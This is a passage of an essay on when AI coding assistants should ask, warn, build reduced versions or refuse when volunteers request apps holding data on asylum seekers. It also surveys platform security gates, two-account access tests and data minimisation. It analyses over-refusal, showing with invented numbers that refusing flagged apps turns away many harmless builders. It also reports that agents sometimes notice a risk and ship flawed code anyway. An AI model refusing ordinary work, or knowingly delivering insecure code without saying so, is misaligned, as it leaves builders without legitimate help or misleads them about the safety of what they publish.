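A better prompt, a newer model or a second opinion helps only if the builder thinks to use it, but the coding assistant receives every request, including those from people who know nothing about security. It could build the app as described without comment, ask a question before starting, build the app and add a warning, build a version that holds less information, or build most of the app and decline one part.

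No study described here tested these choices with charities or activist groups. The research on warnings covers web browsers and programmers, and the AI companies' published rules are general, so applying either to the intake app requires some inference.

### Three requests

Whether a coding assistant should ask, warn or refuse depends on what data the app would hold and who would see it. The table compares these options for an event sign-up page, the intake app, and a live map showing where undocumented people are.

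| Response | Event sign-up page | Intake app | Live map of undocumented people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build silently | Usually right, if the list of names is private | Leaves the access rules to guesswork | Dangerous even if the code has no flaws |
| Ask first | Useful only if attending could put someone at risk | The best start, because the answers decide the access rules | Useful for learning what the group needs the map for |
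| Warn and build | Mostly noise | Helps only if the volunteer can act on the warning | Doesn't protect the people on the map |
| Build a reduced version | Rarely needed | A good first release, with contact details but no stories or identity photos | A way for one person to alert one trusted contact |
| Decline one part | Not needed | Reasonable for the photo upload, until someone has checked it | Right for the live locations |

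If a group wants a sign-up page for a picnic, the assistant should keep the list of names private, say so in one line and build the page. A support evening for gay asylum seekers might need the same page, but a leaked list could out everyone on it. If the request mentions only "an event", the assistant can't tell which kind it is.

The intake app is easier to recognise as risky because the volunteer's request mentions asylum seekers and identity documents, so the assistant need not ask whether these people could be at risk. It still needs to ask whether every caseworker should see every case and whether applicants need accounts.

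The live map would be unsafe even with perfect access control. Suppose a group wants it so that volunteers can reach people quickly during a raid. Every volunteer with access could see where everyone is, so one informer or one seized phone would be enough to expose them all. The assistant should decline to show everyone's live locations and explain why. It could offer a button that lets a person share their location for an hour with a contact they choose. Phone and map companies might still keep records of that location, but the group would not hold a map of everybody.

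### What makes people heed a warning

An assistant can add a warning with almost no effort, but people often ignore warnings. Much of the evidence comes from older research on web browsers. In *You've Been Warned*, Egelman, Cranor and Hong (2008) sent 60 people simulated phishing emails. When the browser interrupted them and made them choose what to do, 79% heeded the warning. Only one participant heeded a warning that didn't interrupt.

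The design of an interrupting warning also affects whether people heed it. In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) studied more than 25 million warnings shown to Chrome and Firefox users. When a browser could not verify a site's secure connection, people continued past about 70% of Chrome's warnings but only a third of Firefox's. In *Improving SSL Warnings*, Felt and colleagues (2015) describe a redesign that Google later tested, with simpler text and a more prominent safe choice. Nearly 30% more users chose to stay safe. The researchers failed to make the warning easy to understand, and they attributed the increase to the visual emphasis on the safe choice.

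Repetition weakens a warning. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues (2015) scanned the brains of people looking at security warnings. Activity in visual processing areas dropped sharply the second time a warning appeared. Warnings that changed in appearance held attention better.

A note at the end of a coding assistant's long message works like a passive browser warning, and Sun and colleagues found that assistants rarely include one. People also don't reliably act on the advice they get. One professional in a study by Mousavi and colleagues asked for a security review and then changed nothing. In *Vibe Coding*, an AIChief article based on reporting by The Verge, SentinelOne security researcher Gabriel Bernadett-Shapiro says users may not grasp the trade-offs they are making, or may dismiss a warning because they consider the risk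 acceptable.

These studies of assistants involved code tests and programmers, so they don't show what a charity volunteer would do after a warning. The volunteer would also have more trouble following the warning than someone warned about a suspicious website, who only has to close it. A volunteer told to "review your row-level security policies before launch" can't do that job.

The assistant should therefore fix what it can and warn only about what remains. If anyone who signs up can read every case, it should change the access rule, because a warning would leave the decision to the person least able to judge it. If the email alerts will copy parts of people's stories into caseworkers' inboxes, only the group can decide whether that is acceptable. The assistant can then stop and offer a safer choice that the volunteer can accept in one word: "The alerts will put part of each story in your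 inboxes. Shall I send only a case number?"

### When a question is better than a guess

Most of the vulnerabilities in the audit by Deng and colleagues were knowledge defects, but the assistant can prevent only some of these by asking questions. The volunteer knows who should be able to read a case, but not how to store a password. Asking the volunteer to choose a method of scrambling passwords would burden them without giving the assistant any useful information, so the assistant should use a good method without asking.

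Dor Zvi, chief executive of Red Access, told Axios that he didn't think it feasible "to educate the whole world around security". He said his mother, who builds things with Lovable, was unlikely to think about "role-based access", meaning access rules that depend on a person's job. But someone who has never heard the term can usually answer a question such as "Should the people who help on Saturdays see everything the manager sees?"

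The AIChief article describes how someone without much technical knowledge worked through such questions. Jeff Rothblum, a government affairs specialist who had last written code in about 2006, made a tool that helps lobbyists fill in forms for congressional committees. He considered what information the tool would handle, how sensitive it was and what a breach would do. The main danger was a leak of confidential strategies, so he kept users' data off his own servers. He said he would pay a security engineer a four- or five-figure sum to review the code before working with more sensitive data. A volunteer-run clinic might struggle to afford such a review.

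Bernadett-Shapiro suggests a simple test: an app needs more care if it handles other people's personal data, even if one person built it in an afternoon. That would include the intake app, but also the picnic page. Jack Cable, who runs the security company Corridor, adds that much of security depends on context, and that an assistant's review can give false reassurance if done without the threat model. The assistant can get some of that context by asking the user.

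Asking someone an unnecessary question also does much less harm than wrongly refusing to build their app. Deng and colleagues cite Lovable's report, from early 2026, that its users were creating more than 100,000 apps a day. Suppose that one in 1,000 of these apps would hold data about at-risk people, and that the assistant recognises 95% of those but wrongly flags 5% of the rest. Each day it would flag 95 of the 100 risky apps and 4,995 of the 99,900 others, so fewer than 2% of the flagged apps would be risky. The proportions are invented, but the problem arises whenever dangerous requests are rare. Refusing every flagged app would turn away about 50 builders of harmless apps for each risky app stopped, while asking a question would take those builders a few seconds.

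If an assistant asks about everything, people will learn to answer without reading the questions. It should ask only when the answer affects what it builds.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic want their models to do

On 29 October, OpenAI updated its Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI says it wants models to exercise good judgement "in situations their instructions don't explicitly address". One such situation is when someone builds a form for asylum seekers and never mentions access control. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that models should take into account the foreseeable consequences of their actions and the circumstances of the people affected.

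It is reasonable to infer that a model following these passages would make the case list private without a specific instruction, though OpenAI did not write them about database rules. An earlier version supports this reading, because in it OpenAI (2025) told models to consider the "plausible implicit goals and preferences of stakeholders" when interpreting a request, and listed third parties among the stakeholders. The woman who fills in the form is a third party to the volunteer's conversation. She can't give the assistant instructions, but it should consider her likely wishes when the volunteer's request leaves something open.

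The Spec also says that a model should state its assumption or ask when something is unclear, sensitive or costly, according to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), an article from a German trade site. One example is an agent that pays bills automatically but checks with the user first if a supplier's bank details have changed. The Spec's 2025 version also warned that too many confirmations could "habituate the user to automatically confirming all requests".

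If the volunteer disagrees with the assistant, OpenAI tends to favour the volunteer's decision. The 2025 version of its Model Spec compared the model to a conscientious employee, who may push back politely but respects the user's final decision, and told models to refuse only when the rules require it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new Spec with an earlier one and found them similar in practice. He quotes a new passage that asks models to consider how a user might respond to "overlooked consequences", but also warns that a model which privately decides what someone really wants is "risking paternalism or worse".

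In the passage's example, a user who might regret sending an angry email would bear most of the consequences. If the volunteer overrules a warning about the intake app, the applicants bear the consequences without having been consulted. Respect for the builder's choices is therefore a weaker reason to go ahead with the intake app than with, say, an app that tracks the builder's own meals.

Mowshowitz noticed two changes to OpenAI's rules that could have opposite effects here. OpenAI now puts more emphasis on "exposing private personal information" when explaining the purpose of its firmest rules. That could support declining to publish an open case list, although building an app that happens to leak may not count as exposing information. OpenAI also now lets users explicitly override the rule on controlling side effects, whose 2025 version counted "expanding permissions to systems or data"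 as a side effect. An impatient volunteer might therefore be able to tell the assistant to open a table and stop asking, though the change may make little practical difference.

In a summary of the constitution it uses to train Claude, Anthropic says it wants Claude to treat users "like intelligent adults capable of deciding what is good for them". It also wants Claude to weigh the values at stake when avoiding harm, and it ranks ethical behaviour above helpfulness when they conflict. "Good for them" refers to the user's own interests, so one can infer that the volunteer has less authority over risks to asylum seekers than over risks to themselves, but the summary doesn't discuss such a case.

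Anthropic relies more on explaining its reasons than on fixed rules, because rules can work badly in situations nobody foresaw. That should help with an unusual request, but it makes the model's response harder to predict. OpenAI's rules are more explicit, but Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't help with difficult cases. The intake app is a difficult case because it could help the applicants but also expose them.

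Both companies acknowledge that their models don't always behave as these documents describe, so a group can't treat either document as a guarantee that the assistant will ask before it builds.

### The case for and against refusing

One clear advantage of a refusal over a warning is that the volunteer can't overlook it. A refusal is also reversible, since the group can come back with a better plan or a professional developer, but nobody can recall a case list after a stranger has copied it. In their audit, Deng and colleagues found that a live platform for healthcare providers exposed a large amount of customer information, and that another flaw let an attacker take full control of the server. If the assistant that built the platform had declined to handle real patient records, those customers would have been safer, as long as the provider didn't then do something equally careless.

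That condition is the main difficulty with refusing. The legal-aid group still has people asking for help, so it might go back to its spreadsheet or try a less careful assistant. The weakest model in the replay experiment by Deng and colleagues did clearly worse than the other two. If only the most careful assistants refuse, less careful ones will tend to build the most sensitive apps.

Some invented numbers show what the decision depends on. Suppose that an intake app has a 30% chance of exposing cases if a careful assistant builds it and a 60% chance if a careless one does, while the spreadsheet has a 10% chance. The careful assistant refuses, a share *q* of groups go back to their spreadsheets, and the rest use the careless assistant. The average risk is then:

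0.10*q* + 0.60(1 − *q*)

This is below 30% only if *q* is greater than 0.6, so refusing reduces exposure only if more than 60% of the groups go back to their spreadsheets. If the careful assistant could get its own risk down to 15%, that threshold would rise to 90%. The case for refusing gets weaker as assistants get safer. It also depends on how risky the spreadsheets are. If a spreadsheet had a 40% chance of exposing cases, refusing would increase exposure whatever the groups did next.

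A shared spreadsheet can be fairly safe from strangers if the group opens it only to named accounts, because an established company runs the login and access doesn't depend on a coding assistant remembering a rule. If anyone with the link can open it, a single forwarded message can expose every case. Either way, each caseworker can usually read and copy the whole file, so it offers little protection from an informer among the volunteers. An app that limits caseworkers to their own cases could protect better against informers, but only if its access rules work.

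The spreadsheet can also harm people without leaking, since an asylum seeker whose request gets lost in it may miss a legal deadline. An assistant that considers only the risk of a leak will overlook this. But the new app might hold much more than the spreadsheet, such as photos of identity documents. To compare the two fairly, the assistant needs to consider what each would hold and who could access it.

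Refusals can also make later requests less safe. If the assistant refuses whenever someone mentions asylum seekers, the volunteer may try again with "clients". Without knowing who the clients are, the assistant might build a form suited to a hairdresser's. Groups that serve stigmatised people would have this problem most often, since an honest description of their work sounds dangerous, while a shop collecting the same names and phone numbers would get its app at once.

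For the intake app, these arguments favour building a reduced version. The assistant can start with a form that collects only what a caseworker needs for the first call, and add fields for stories and photos once someone has checked the access rules. The group then has a working form on the first day and less reason to look for a tool with weaker safeguards. Refusal makes more sense when no reduced version would be safe enough, or when the assistant knows that outsiders can read a case list and can see that the volunteer intends to publish it.

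### Unsafe for its users, or built to harm someone

An assistant might refuse to build an app because it would endanger its users or because the person asking wants to harm somebody. Either reason could apply to the live map. A rights group that wants to reach people during a raid has a good aim, but the design is dangerous. Someone else might want the same map to find undocumented people and threaten them, and better security would only make it more useful for that.

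The assistant should make clear which kind of refusal it is giving. If the design is the problem, it can explain what would have to change and offer an alternative. If it only says it can't help, the legal-aid volunteer may conclude that the company disapproves of asylum seekers, and won't learn about the risk.

Some refusals based on a tool's purpose follow fairly directly from published rules. The red lines in OpenAI's 2025 Spec, which Mowshowitz reports are unchanged, prohibit using its models for "persecution or mass surveillance". That rule seems to cover a map for hunting down undocumented people, although this is an inference. Cases are harder when people disagree about whether the aim is harmful, as they might over ICEBlock's map of immigration agents or Cancel the Hate's reports on alleged critics of Charlie Kirk.

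If AI companies settled such disputes by refusing, they would gain considerable power over which political groups can make software. OpenAI gives a related reason for not training its models to obey or disobey based on its own view of what is good for society. Doing so would put the company in the position of "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". Critics could reply that building whatever people ask for also has moral consequences. One partial answer is to judge an app by what it does to identifiable people and apply the same standard to every side. If an assistant declines to publish the home addresses of one group's opponents, it should also decline to do this for rival groups.

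The assistant can ask what the software is for, but it can't check the answer. Someone looking for undocumented people could claim to work for a legal-aid group. For the live map, the assistant doesn't need to know whether the claim is true, because showing the locations would be dangerous either way. It should rely on the stated purpose only when it can't decide from the design alone how to respond.

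### Asking without creating a new record

An assistant's questions about risk can themselves put people at risk. If it asks, "Are your applicants undocumented, and which countries are they from?", the answer goes into a chat history linked to the volunteer's account. Courts and investigators have already sought such histories, and the company may look at them too. OpenAI wrote in its 2025 Spec that its models should not act as enforcers of the law, but that it uses automated monitoring for policy violations. After human review, it may refer cases to law enforcement if they involve an imminent threat of serious physical harm or another severe risk to public safety. An intake form is unlikely to lead to a referral, but a volunteer describing people in hiding might not want anyone at the company to read the conversation.

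An assistant with memory features could repeat the answer in another setting. KIberblick reports that, under the current Spec, models should respect the setting in which they learned something. In its example, a user has told the model that she is pregnant, and the model must not reveal this in a message it drafts to her colleagues. KIberblick advises teams to keep other people's personal data out of the assistant's memory. For the legal-aid group, the safest answer would reveal little even if the assistant repeated it in the wrong place.

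The volunteer has already mentioned asylum seekers, so asking about harm adds little to the record of the intake app. The same question could lead a group that had asked only for "a membership form" to reveal much more about itself. In both cases the assistant can ask what the data is and what could happen if it leaked, without asking who the people are.

If the volunteer asks for the form and the caseworkers' page, the assistant could reply, "Before I start, could you answer two questions without naming anyone or describing a real case? If a stranger read one of these records, could someone be seriously harmed? Should each caseworker see every case, or only their own?"

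The volunteer answers, "Yes, badly. Only their own, but our coordinator needs to see them all."

The assistant could then ask, "What does a caseworker need to know before the first call?" The volunteer writes, "A phone number, which language to use, and when it's safe to ring."

"Then I'll start with those and leave out the stories and identity photos for now," the assistant could reply. "Only the assigned caseworker and the coordinator will be able to open a case. Please test it with made-up people and keep real records out of this chat."

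The volunteer has now given the assistant the main access rule and a shorter list of data without saying who the applicants are or what they fear. If the volunteer had answered "I don't know" to the first question, the assistant should have treated that as a yes.

The assistant may not remember this conversation when the volunteer returns a month later to add a page of caseworkers' notes. So it can write the rule into the project's standing instructions, without needing to explain the reason: "Only the assigned caseworker and the coordinator may read a case or its notes."

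## Safeguards for builders who cannot read the code

A rule in the project's standing instructions protects applicants only if the coding assistant follows it, and the volunteer can't read the code to check. The tools therefore have to enforce the rule or show in plain words that it has failed. App builders and database hosts already do some of this in their general-purpose products. None of the evidence on how well these safeguards work comes from civil society apps.

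### A private start with invented people

Only the people making a new app should be able to use it until someone deliberately opens it to others. Not all app-building tools work this way. When a customer publishes an app for the first time, Lovable preselects access for anyone with the link, although customers on its Free and Pro plans can switch to "Invite only". According to Replit's *Private deployments*, apps are public by default in a personal workspace but private in an organisation's, so a volunteer using a personal account gets the riskier setting.

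The intake app needs a public form and a private page for caseworkers, but the audience setting applies to a whole app. The assistant could publish them as two apps and restrict the caseworkers' app. On Replit this takes no code, because Replit supplies the sign-in screen. But if both apps use one database and the public form connects to it directly, the database still needs its own access rules to keep the public from reading the cases through that connection.

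The volunteer should enter only made-up cases while building the app, because an unfinished app can leak data in unexpected ways. Lovable's *Privacy and security settings* describes preview links that let anyone open the version in progress without an account, even when the published app is restricted. If the app contained real cases, a forwarded link could expose the people in them.

Tests need invented records too. *Privacy rules checker*, a guide to a feature of the older app-making tool Bubble, tells users to add sample data before running the checker, because it needs records to show whether strangers can see them.

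### Ready-made parts and closed databases

An assistant that writes login code from scratch can leave out the password check, as happened in one of the audited apps. Connecting a login service that many other apps already use is safer. Such a service can also offer protections the volunteer wouldn't think to request. Lovable, for example, has a setting that rejects passwords known to have leaked elsewhere.

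Tested components for permissions help in a similar way, but the group still has to specify who may see what. Base44 recommends access rules as the customer builds, and its scan looks for rules that users could bypass. *Running a security scan* gives the example of a rule that relies on a profile field users can edit, like the editable label that could give an informer a caseworker's access. The suggested fix locks the field so that only the app's editors can change it.

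The database should refuse every request until a rule allows it. Supabase's version of this default reached existing projects on 30 October, according to Abbi Labs' *Security monitoring for AI-built apps*, a page selling a scanner. Older tables keep their existing access settings, and many are open. Abbi Labs cites a September study in which the security company UpGuard checked about 300,000 websites that use Supabase and found 16,326 databases with tables that anyone could read. More than half of them contained personal data.

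The tools can also keep secret keys out of the browser. If a customer pastes a key into the chat, Lovable detects it and helps store it separately, so only code on the server uses it. Supabase automatically cancels any of its newer secret keys that turn up in public code on GitHub. That would limit the damage if the volunteer posted the intake app's code there for another legal-aid group and forgot to remove the key.

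### The two-account test

The volunteer can't read the access rules but knows what they should do. The two-account test checks whether the rules work that way, using two invented caseworkers, Ana and Ben, and a stranger. The volunteer assigns one made-up case to Ana and another to Ben. Ana and Ben then each try to open the other's case, and the stranger tries to open both.

The requests must go straight to the server or database, because the web page may hide cases that the database would still send. The assistant can write a short program that signs in as each person and makes the requests. The test should also check that Ana can open her own case. If she can't, the case may never have been saved, and Ben's failure to open it would not show that the case is protected.

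Suppose the intake app lets anyone sign up, its database lets every signed-in user read all cases, and its identity photos are in a public container. The test would give these results:

| Request | Should it work? | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Ana opens her own case | Yes | It opens |
| Ana opens Ben's case | No | **It opens** |
| Ben opens Ana's case | No | **It opens** |
| The stranger asks for both cases without signing in | No | Nothing comes back |
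| The stranger creates an account and asks again | No | **Both cases open** |
| The stranger follows a link to an identity photo | No | **The photo opens** |
| Ana changes the phone number in Ben's case | No | The number stays the same |

The assistant should report this without technical terms: "This isn't safe to publish yet. Ana and Ben can read each other's cases. Anyone who creates an account can read both, and anyone with the link can open an identity photo. People who haven't signed in can't read the cases." The volunteer can then ask for a fix and run the test again.

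A database may ignore a forbidden change without returning an error, so after trying to change a record, the program should sign in as Ben and read the phone number again to see whether it changed.

A full test tries every combination of three kinds of record (cases, notes and photos), three actions (reading, changing and deleting) and three people who should be denied access (the other caseworker, a stranger without an account and a stranger with one). That makes 27 requests, which a program can send in seconds, so the assistant can repeat the test after every change to the app.

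Some existing products do part of this. In April, Supabase's *Feature Preview* (2026) introduced a tool that runs a database query as a chosen user or as someone who hasn't signed in, and shows which policies applied. It tests only reading data, because a test change could trigger real actions, such as a message to another service. The tool described in Replit's *Black box pen tests* is closer to the full test. An AI agent attacks the running preview of the app, once without signing in and once as an invented user, and adds a second invented user when it needs to check whether one account can reach another's records. The signed-in part works only for apps that use Clerk, a login service.

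Passing the test means only that those requests failed. The test doesn't detect injection flaws, and it doesn't protect against an informer with a caseworker's account, an attacker who has stolen Ben's password, or a legal demand to the database company. It also doesn't protect copies of stories in caseworkers' inboxes.

### Gates that block and gates that advise

A failed test protects people only if it stops the release. Agents sometimes notice a risk and deliver the flawed code anyway, so Deng and colleagues recommend that an unresolved risk block the agent's work instead of producing a warning or a code comment.

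Since 1 June, Lovable has automatically checked apps before publication, which takes 10 to 15 seconds (Lovable, 2026). The checks cover database rules and outside packages with known flaws, among other things, but not the app's own code. To have that checked, the customer has to start a longer review, which is free and usually takes 3 to 13 minutes, according to Lovable's *Security view*. So if the intake app's server doesn't verify who sent a "list all cases" request, the automatic checks may miss the flaw.

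Even a critical finding doesn't normally stop publication. Lovable shows the number of critical findings and, for apps that use its built-in database, opens a window with a "Publish anyway" button. Customers on every plan can turn on a setting that blocks publication instead. Lovable recommends this setting for every workspace but turns it on by default only for new Enterprise workspaces. Dismissed findings don't trigger the block, and Lovable warns that passing the check "does not prove that your app is secure".

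A check at the Publish button can also come too late. When a Lovable customer accepts a draft, its changes to the database structure and file storage settings take effect in the live app immediately, even though the new pages are not yet published. If a draft made the photo container public, strangers could open the photos before the next check.

When Replit introduced its scan, customers could turn it off (Replit, *September 26, 2025*, 2025). Replit now always scans before publication, but a setting determines whether a critical finding blocks the app. Replit's *Publishing* lists that setting among those that "most builders never need to change". Base44 shows a warning but lets the customer publish.

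The table shows how these services worked in November and early December 2026.

| Service | Automatic | Left to the customer | Blocks publication? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lovable | Checks of database rules and packages | Starting the full code review | Only with a setting that is usually off at first |
| Replit | A scan before every publication | Starting a full code review (paid plans) or simulated attack | Only if the blocking setting is on |
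| Base44 | A security status beside the publish button | Running the scan, and paying for code analysis | No |
| Supabase | No outside access to new tables, and alerts about unprotected ones | Writing the right access rules | It doesn't publish apps |

Someone who uses a coding assistant such as Claude Code or Codex outside an app builder may have no publish button that can be blocked until the app passes a security check. The database company or web host can provide some of the missing protection. For example, Supabase lets assistants run its security checks, but someone has to ask for them.

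### Alerts after release

An app that nobody has changed can become unsafe when researchers discover a flaw in a package it uses. Replit's *Project Security Center* describes how Replit automatically checks published apps against new reports of such flaws. Replit can also prepare a repair and email the customer, but both settings are off by default. The customer then has to apply the repair, pay for the agent's work and publish the app again. A volunteer who has moved on to another project may not do any of this.

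Some protection works without the customer's attention. Replit blocks known malicious packages when an agent tries to install them, for every customer and with no setup. Supabase sends alerts about unprotected tables and emails owners a weekly summary of security problems. These messages would help the legal-aid group only if the owner's address belonged to someone still working there, so an assistant could ask for a shared email address during setup.

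### How much the scans miss

The documentation for these scanners doesn't give the share of real flaws they miss or the share of their warnings that are false, the two figures a group most needs. Lovable reports that, in its own testing, remembering customers' earlier decisions reduced ignored findings by about 20%. That suggests fewer irrelevant warnings, but customers also ignore real ones. Remembering decisions could also carry a mistake into later scans, for example if a volunteer wrongly called an open database table intentional.

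The nearest accuracy figures come from different products, the AI auditors that Deng and colleagues used on 200 apps. Checking ruled out 44% of the suspected flaws left after merging duplicates. An AI agent that tried to trigger each flaw did most of this ruling out, and people then rejected only 8% of the flaws that remained. Scanners that attack the running app should therefore produce fewer false alarms than scanners that only read its code.

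The auditors also seemed to miss little, though the human check was too small to rule out a miss rate as high as 15%. Each app had four audits averaging nearly 10 minutes. A 15-second check of database rules is unlikely to do as well.

KIberblick's *Lovable-Apps* (2026) reports on an analysis of 34,545 Lovable projects by the Hamburg security company Crissy Field and the newspaper Handelsblatt. The projects all used Supabase and appeared in a web archive between December 2025 and September 2026. Of these, 24,664 (71%) sent database records to visitors who hadn't logged in, and 7,403 (21%) sent records containing email addresses. The exposed data included passport details and more than 200,000 chat messages.

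These figures don't measure how well Lovable's scanner works. Some of the records, such as a shop's product listings, were probably public on purpose. Many of the apps may have gone online before the automatic checks began, and some builders may have received warnings and published anyway. But the data was open whether the scanner missed the flaws or the builders dismissed its warnings.

### The education app

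A case from February 2026 shows what can happen when a scan's findings are only advisory. Taimur Khan, an entrepreneur with a background in software engineering, examined an app hosted by Lovable in which teachers wrote exam questions and students looked up grades. He found 16 vulnerabilities, six of them critical, and more than 18,000 exposed user records. TechRadar's *Vibe coding service Lovable accused of hosting malware-ridden apps* confirms these numbers, although its headline wrongly describes the flaws as malware.

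The fullest account is The Daily Perspective's *The App That Looked Fine and Wasn't* (2026), an AI-written article that draws on reporting by The Register, so its details deserve some caution. It reports a total of 18,697 records, 870 of which exposed a user's full personal information. The users included students at two Californian universities and at schools, and some of the school students were probably children. A stranger could change grades, delete accounts and send mass emails through the app.

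The main flaw was a reversed access check. The AI wrote it to keep ordinary users out of restricted functions, but it refused everyone who had signed in and admitted everyone who hadn't. A test with only two signed-in accounts would have passed, because the app would have refused both. Trying the same functions without signing in would have exposed the mistake.

Lovable's security chief, Igor Andriushchenko, replied that every project comes with a free scan before publication and that users decide whether to follow its recommendations, which this user had not done. He added that Lovable had not generated all of the code and did not host the database. Khan had reportedly raised the problem earlier, but his support ticket was closed. Andriushchenko said that Lovable received a proper report only on 26 February and acted within minutes.

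Khan argued that Lovable shared responsibility because it had displayed the app on its showcase page, where the app received more than 100,000 views. SC Media's *Lovable platform faces scrutiny over app vulnerabilities and data leak* also reports criticism of the company's position that users must fix problems before publishing.

Only the builder can say whether a teaching assistant should see every student's grades, and if Lovable's account is right, this builder ignored advice that might have prevented the leak. But no school wants strangers to delete its accounts, so a platform can test whether they can without knowing anything else about the app. It can also refuse to promote an app with unresolved critical findings. It is reasonable to hold builders responsible for saying who should have access, and platforms for not releasing an app that visibly breaks those rules.

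Lovable's current defaults might not stop someone from publishing a similar app. Its warning window opens only for apps that use the built-in database, and this app used a database hosted elsewhere. The builder would see a count of any critical findings but could still publish.

### The case against stronger safeguards

A scan can make people too confident. If the volunteer sees "No issues found", they may enter real cases that they would otherwise have kept in the spreadsheet. Lovable, Replit and Base44 all state that a scan has limits or that customers remain responsible for security, but someone who can't review code can't do much with that warning. A list of the actions tested is more useful, because a result such as "Ben could not open Ana's case" is harder to mistake for a promise about everything else.

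Gates can also block urgent repairs. In *Blocking deploy of security vulnerabilities is not acceptable*, a thread on the forum of the web host Railway, a customer objects to the host refusing to deploy apps that contain packages with known flaws. The customer argues that the gate would delay the fix for a worse problem that an attacker might already be exploiting, and suggests a warning with a deadline instead. That may suit a programmer who understands the trade-off. The volunteer could more safely take the app offline until the assistant had fixed both problems, though asylum seekers would lose the form until then.

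Automatic fixes can cause a similar problem. If anyone can run a server function, Base44 can change it to require a signed-in user, but warns that this may break pages meant for visitors without accounts. On the intake app, such a fix could stop asylum seekers from submitting the form. The assistant should also test that someone without an account can still add a case.

Relying on one company's safeguards makes it harder for a group to switch to another company. If caseworkers sign in through Replit, the group needs a new login system before it can move the app elsewhere. Apps that use Lovable's built-in database stop answering requests when the customer runs out of credits, so a group's intake form could stop working if nobody notices that the credits need topping up.

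The most serious objection for at-risk people is that one company may hold the chats, code, database and login records. Base44 states that it doesn't use end-to-end encryption, so its administrators can access customers' data if needed. A single legal demand or mistake by the company could then expose everything. The Stack reported in April that Lovable had itself exposed customers' project chats. Spreading the data across several companies would avoid this, but it would add places where data could leak and settings the volunteer has to get right. The bundled protections are probably worth this risk for a group mainly worried about criminals and informers, but they offer much less to a group whose main fear is a government that can compel the company to hand over its records.

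## What a group can decide before it collects data

A group can limit what a leak or a legal demand would reveal by collecting less data, since no company can hand over a record it never received. This doesn't require a programmer. In Community IT Innovators' *Nonprofit Better Deal for Data Pledge with Jim Fruchterman*, Fruchterman, who has spent decades building software for nonprofits, suggests that groups serving immigrants might not record immigration status at all.

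The International Committee of the Red Cross's data protection handbook gives humanitarian organisations a practical test. In *Basic principles of data protection*, Marelli (2024) asks them to separate what is "nice to know" from what is "necessary to know" to help someone. No study described here measured how much harm this prevents in civil society apps, but its effect on the intake app is easy to work out.

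### The intake form, field by field

To make the first call, a caseworker needs little of what the first version of the form asked for.

| Field | Decision | What the group does instead |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Make less precise | Ask what to call the person, and accept any name |
| Phone number | Keep briefly | Delete the whole record 14 days after submission |
| Address | Drop | Ask which of the group's offices is nearest |
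| Country of origin | Drop | Ask which language to use |
| Story | Keep offline | Hear it in person and write it in a paper file |
| Identity document | Keep offline | Look at it in person, and copy it only if the case requires a copy |
| Safe time to ring | Add | Delete it with the phone number |
| Urgent deadline | Add | Ask only whether there is one in the next two weeks |

The deadline question lets caseworkers tell whom to ring first without reading the stories. Dropping the stories also keeps them from the email and translation companies. The alert to caseworkers can simply read "New request".

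Removing a field from the page may leave its data in the database. ShanShan Pa, a data governance specialist writing for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, asked an AI system to remove the payment feature from an experimental app. The feature disappeared from the screen, but the keys to the payment service stayed in the app until Pa asked the system to remove them. The volunteer should ask the assistant to delete the old columns and photos, then check the database's dashboard to confirm that they are gone.

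### What a full leak would reveal

Suppose the group receives 300 requests a year. The first version of the app keeps them all, so after two years it holds 600. The redesigned version keeps each request for only 14 days, so it holds about 12 at a time (300 × 14/365). The table compares what a full leak of each version would expose, using one invented applicant.

| | First version | Redesigned version |
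|---|---|---|
| People exposed | 600 | About 12 |
| Her record | Full name, phone number, home address, Eritrea, a story that names her brother, a passport photo | "Sara", phone number, Tigrinya, north office, after 6 p.m., urgent |
| A criminal | Could steal her identity or blackmail her | Could send her phishing texts |
| An abusive husband | Would learn where she lives | Could confirm that she contacted the group, if he knows her number |
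| The state she fled | Could identify her and her brother | Would have to trace the number first |
| The state she lives in | Could go to her home | Could ask the phone company who owns the number |

The second leak is still serious. Marelli points out that even a simple list of names can put people at risk of persecution, and so can a phone number on an asylum group's list.

Deletion also protects only the records removed before an intruder gets in. An intruder who stays in the database for a year can copy all 300 requests as they arrive. If the host keeps backups for a week after the app deletes a record, a thief who also gets the backups would have 21 days of requests, from about 17 people. The group should ask how long its suppliers keep copies.

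Burglars can steal paper files and officials can seize them, but nobody can find them by scanning the internet. Marelli advises organisations to plan how they would protect, move or safely destroy records in an emergency. A group should take legal advice on that plan, because destroying records after a legal demand for them can be a crime.

Some records need to last, because an asylum appeal can take years and the group's file may contain evidence that the client can't replace. The group can delete the online request after two weeks but keep the paper file for as long as the client may need it. It should also check who is behind any request to erase a file. Marelli describes a case in which an organisation may refuse because it suspects that someone is pressuring the person who asked, and that erasure would leave them unprotected.

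### A rule for choosing the tool

Once a group knows what it must collect, it can choose a tool by working down this list and stopping at the first option that fits:

1. If the app will hold no personal data, generate it.
2. If it will hold personal data, use an existing tool with a recent independent audit.
3. If no such tool does the job, generate an app, but only if a qualified outsider will review it before launch and after every change that affects access, and somebody will maintain it.
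4. If the group can't arrange that, do without an app. Use a phone line, paper, or a spreadsheet open only to named accounts.

A group whose main fear is a government should also make sure, before it puts records in a hosted tool, that it alone holds the key that decrypts them.

Under this rule, the group would use an existing form tool for the intake app. The volunteer can still generate the public website, with opening hours, a map of the offices and a link to the form. The rule is stricter than necessary for a picnic guest list, but an ordinary form service can handle that too. Fruchterman similarly recommends that most nonprofits wait for proven AI products instead of building their own.

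### Existing tools and their audits

The tools below were made for human rights or humanitarian work, or are widely used in it, so their audits are direct evidence about software that civil society groups use, but not about AI-built apps.

KoboToolbox, a form and survey service run by a nonprofit, is the easiest replacement for the intake form. According to UNDP's *KoboToolbox*, a group can open a free account, choose a global or a European server, and collect answers through any browser. KoboToolbox's security page, updated on 6 November, describes a setting that encrypts each submission before it reaches the server. The group has to turn this setting on. Only someone with the group's private key can then read the submissions, on their own computer, so the group must not lose the key.

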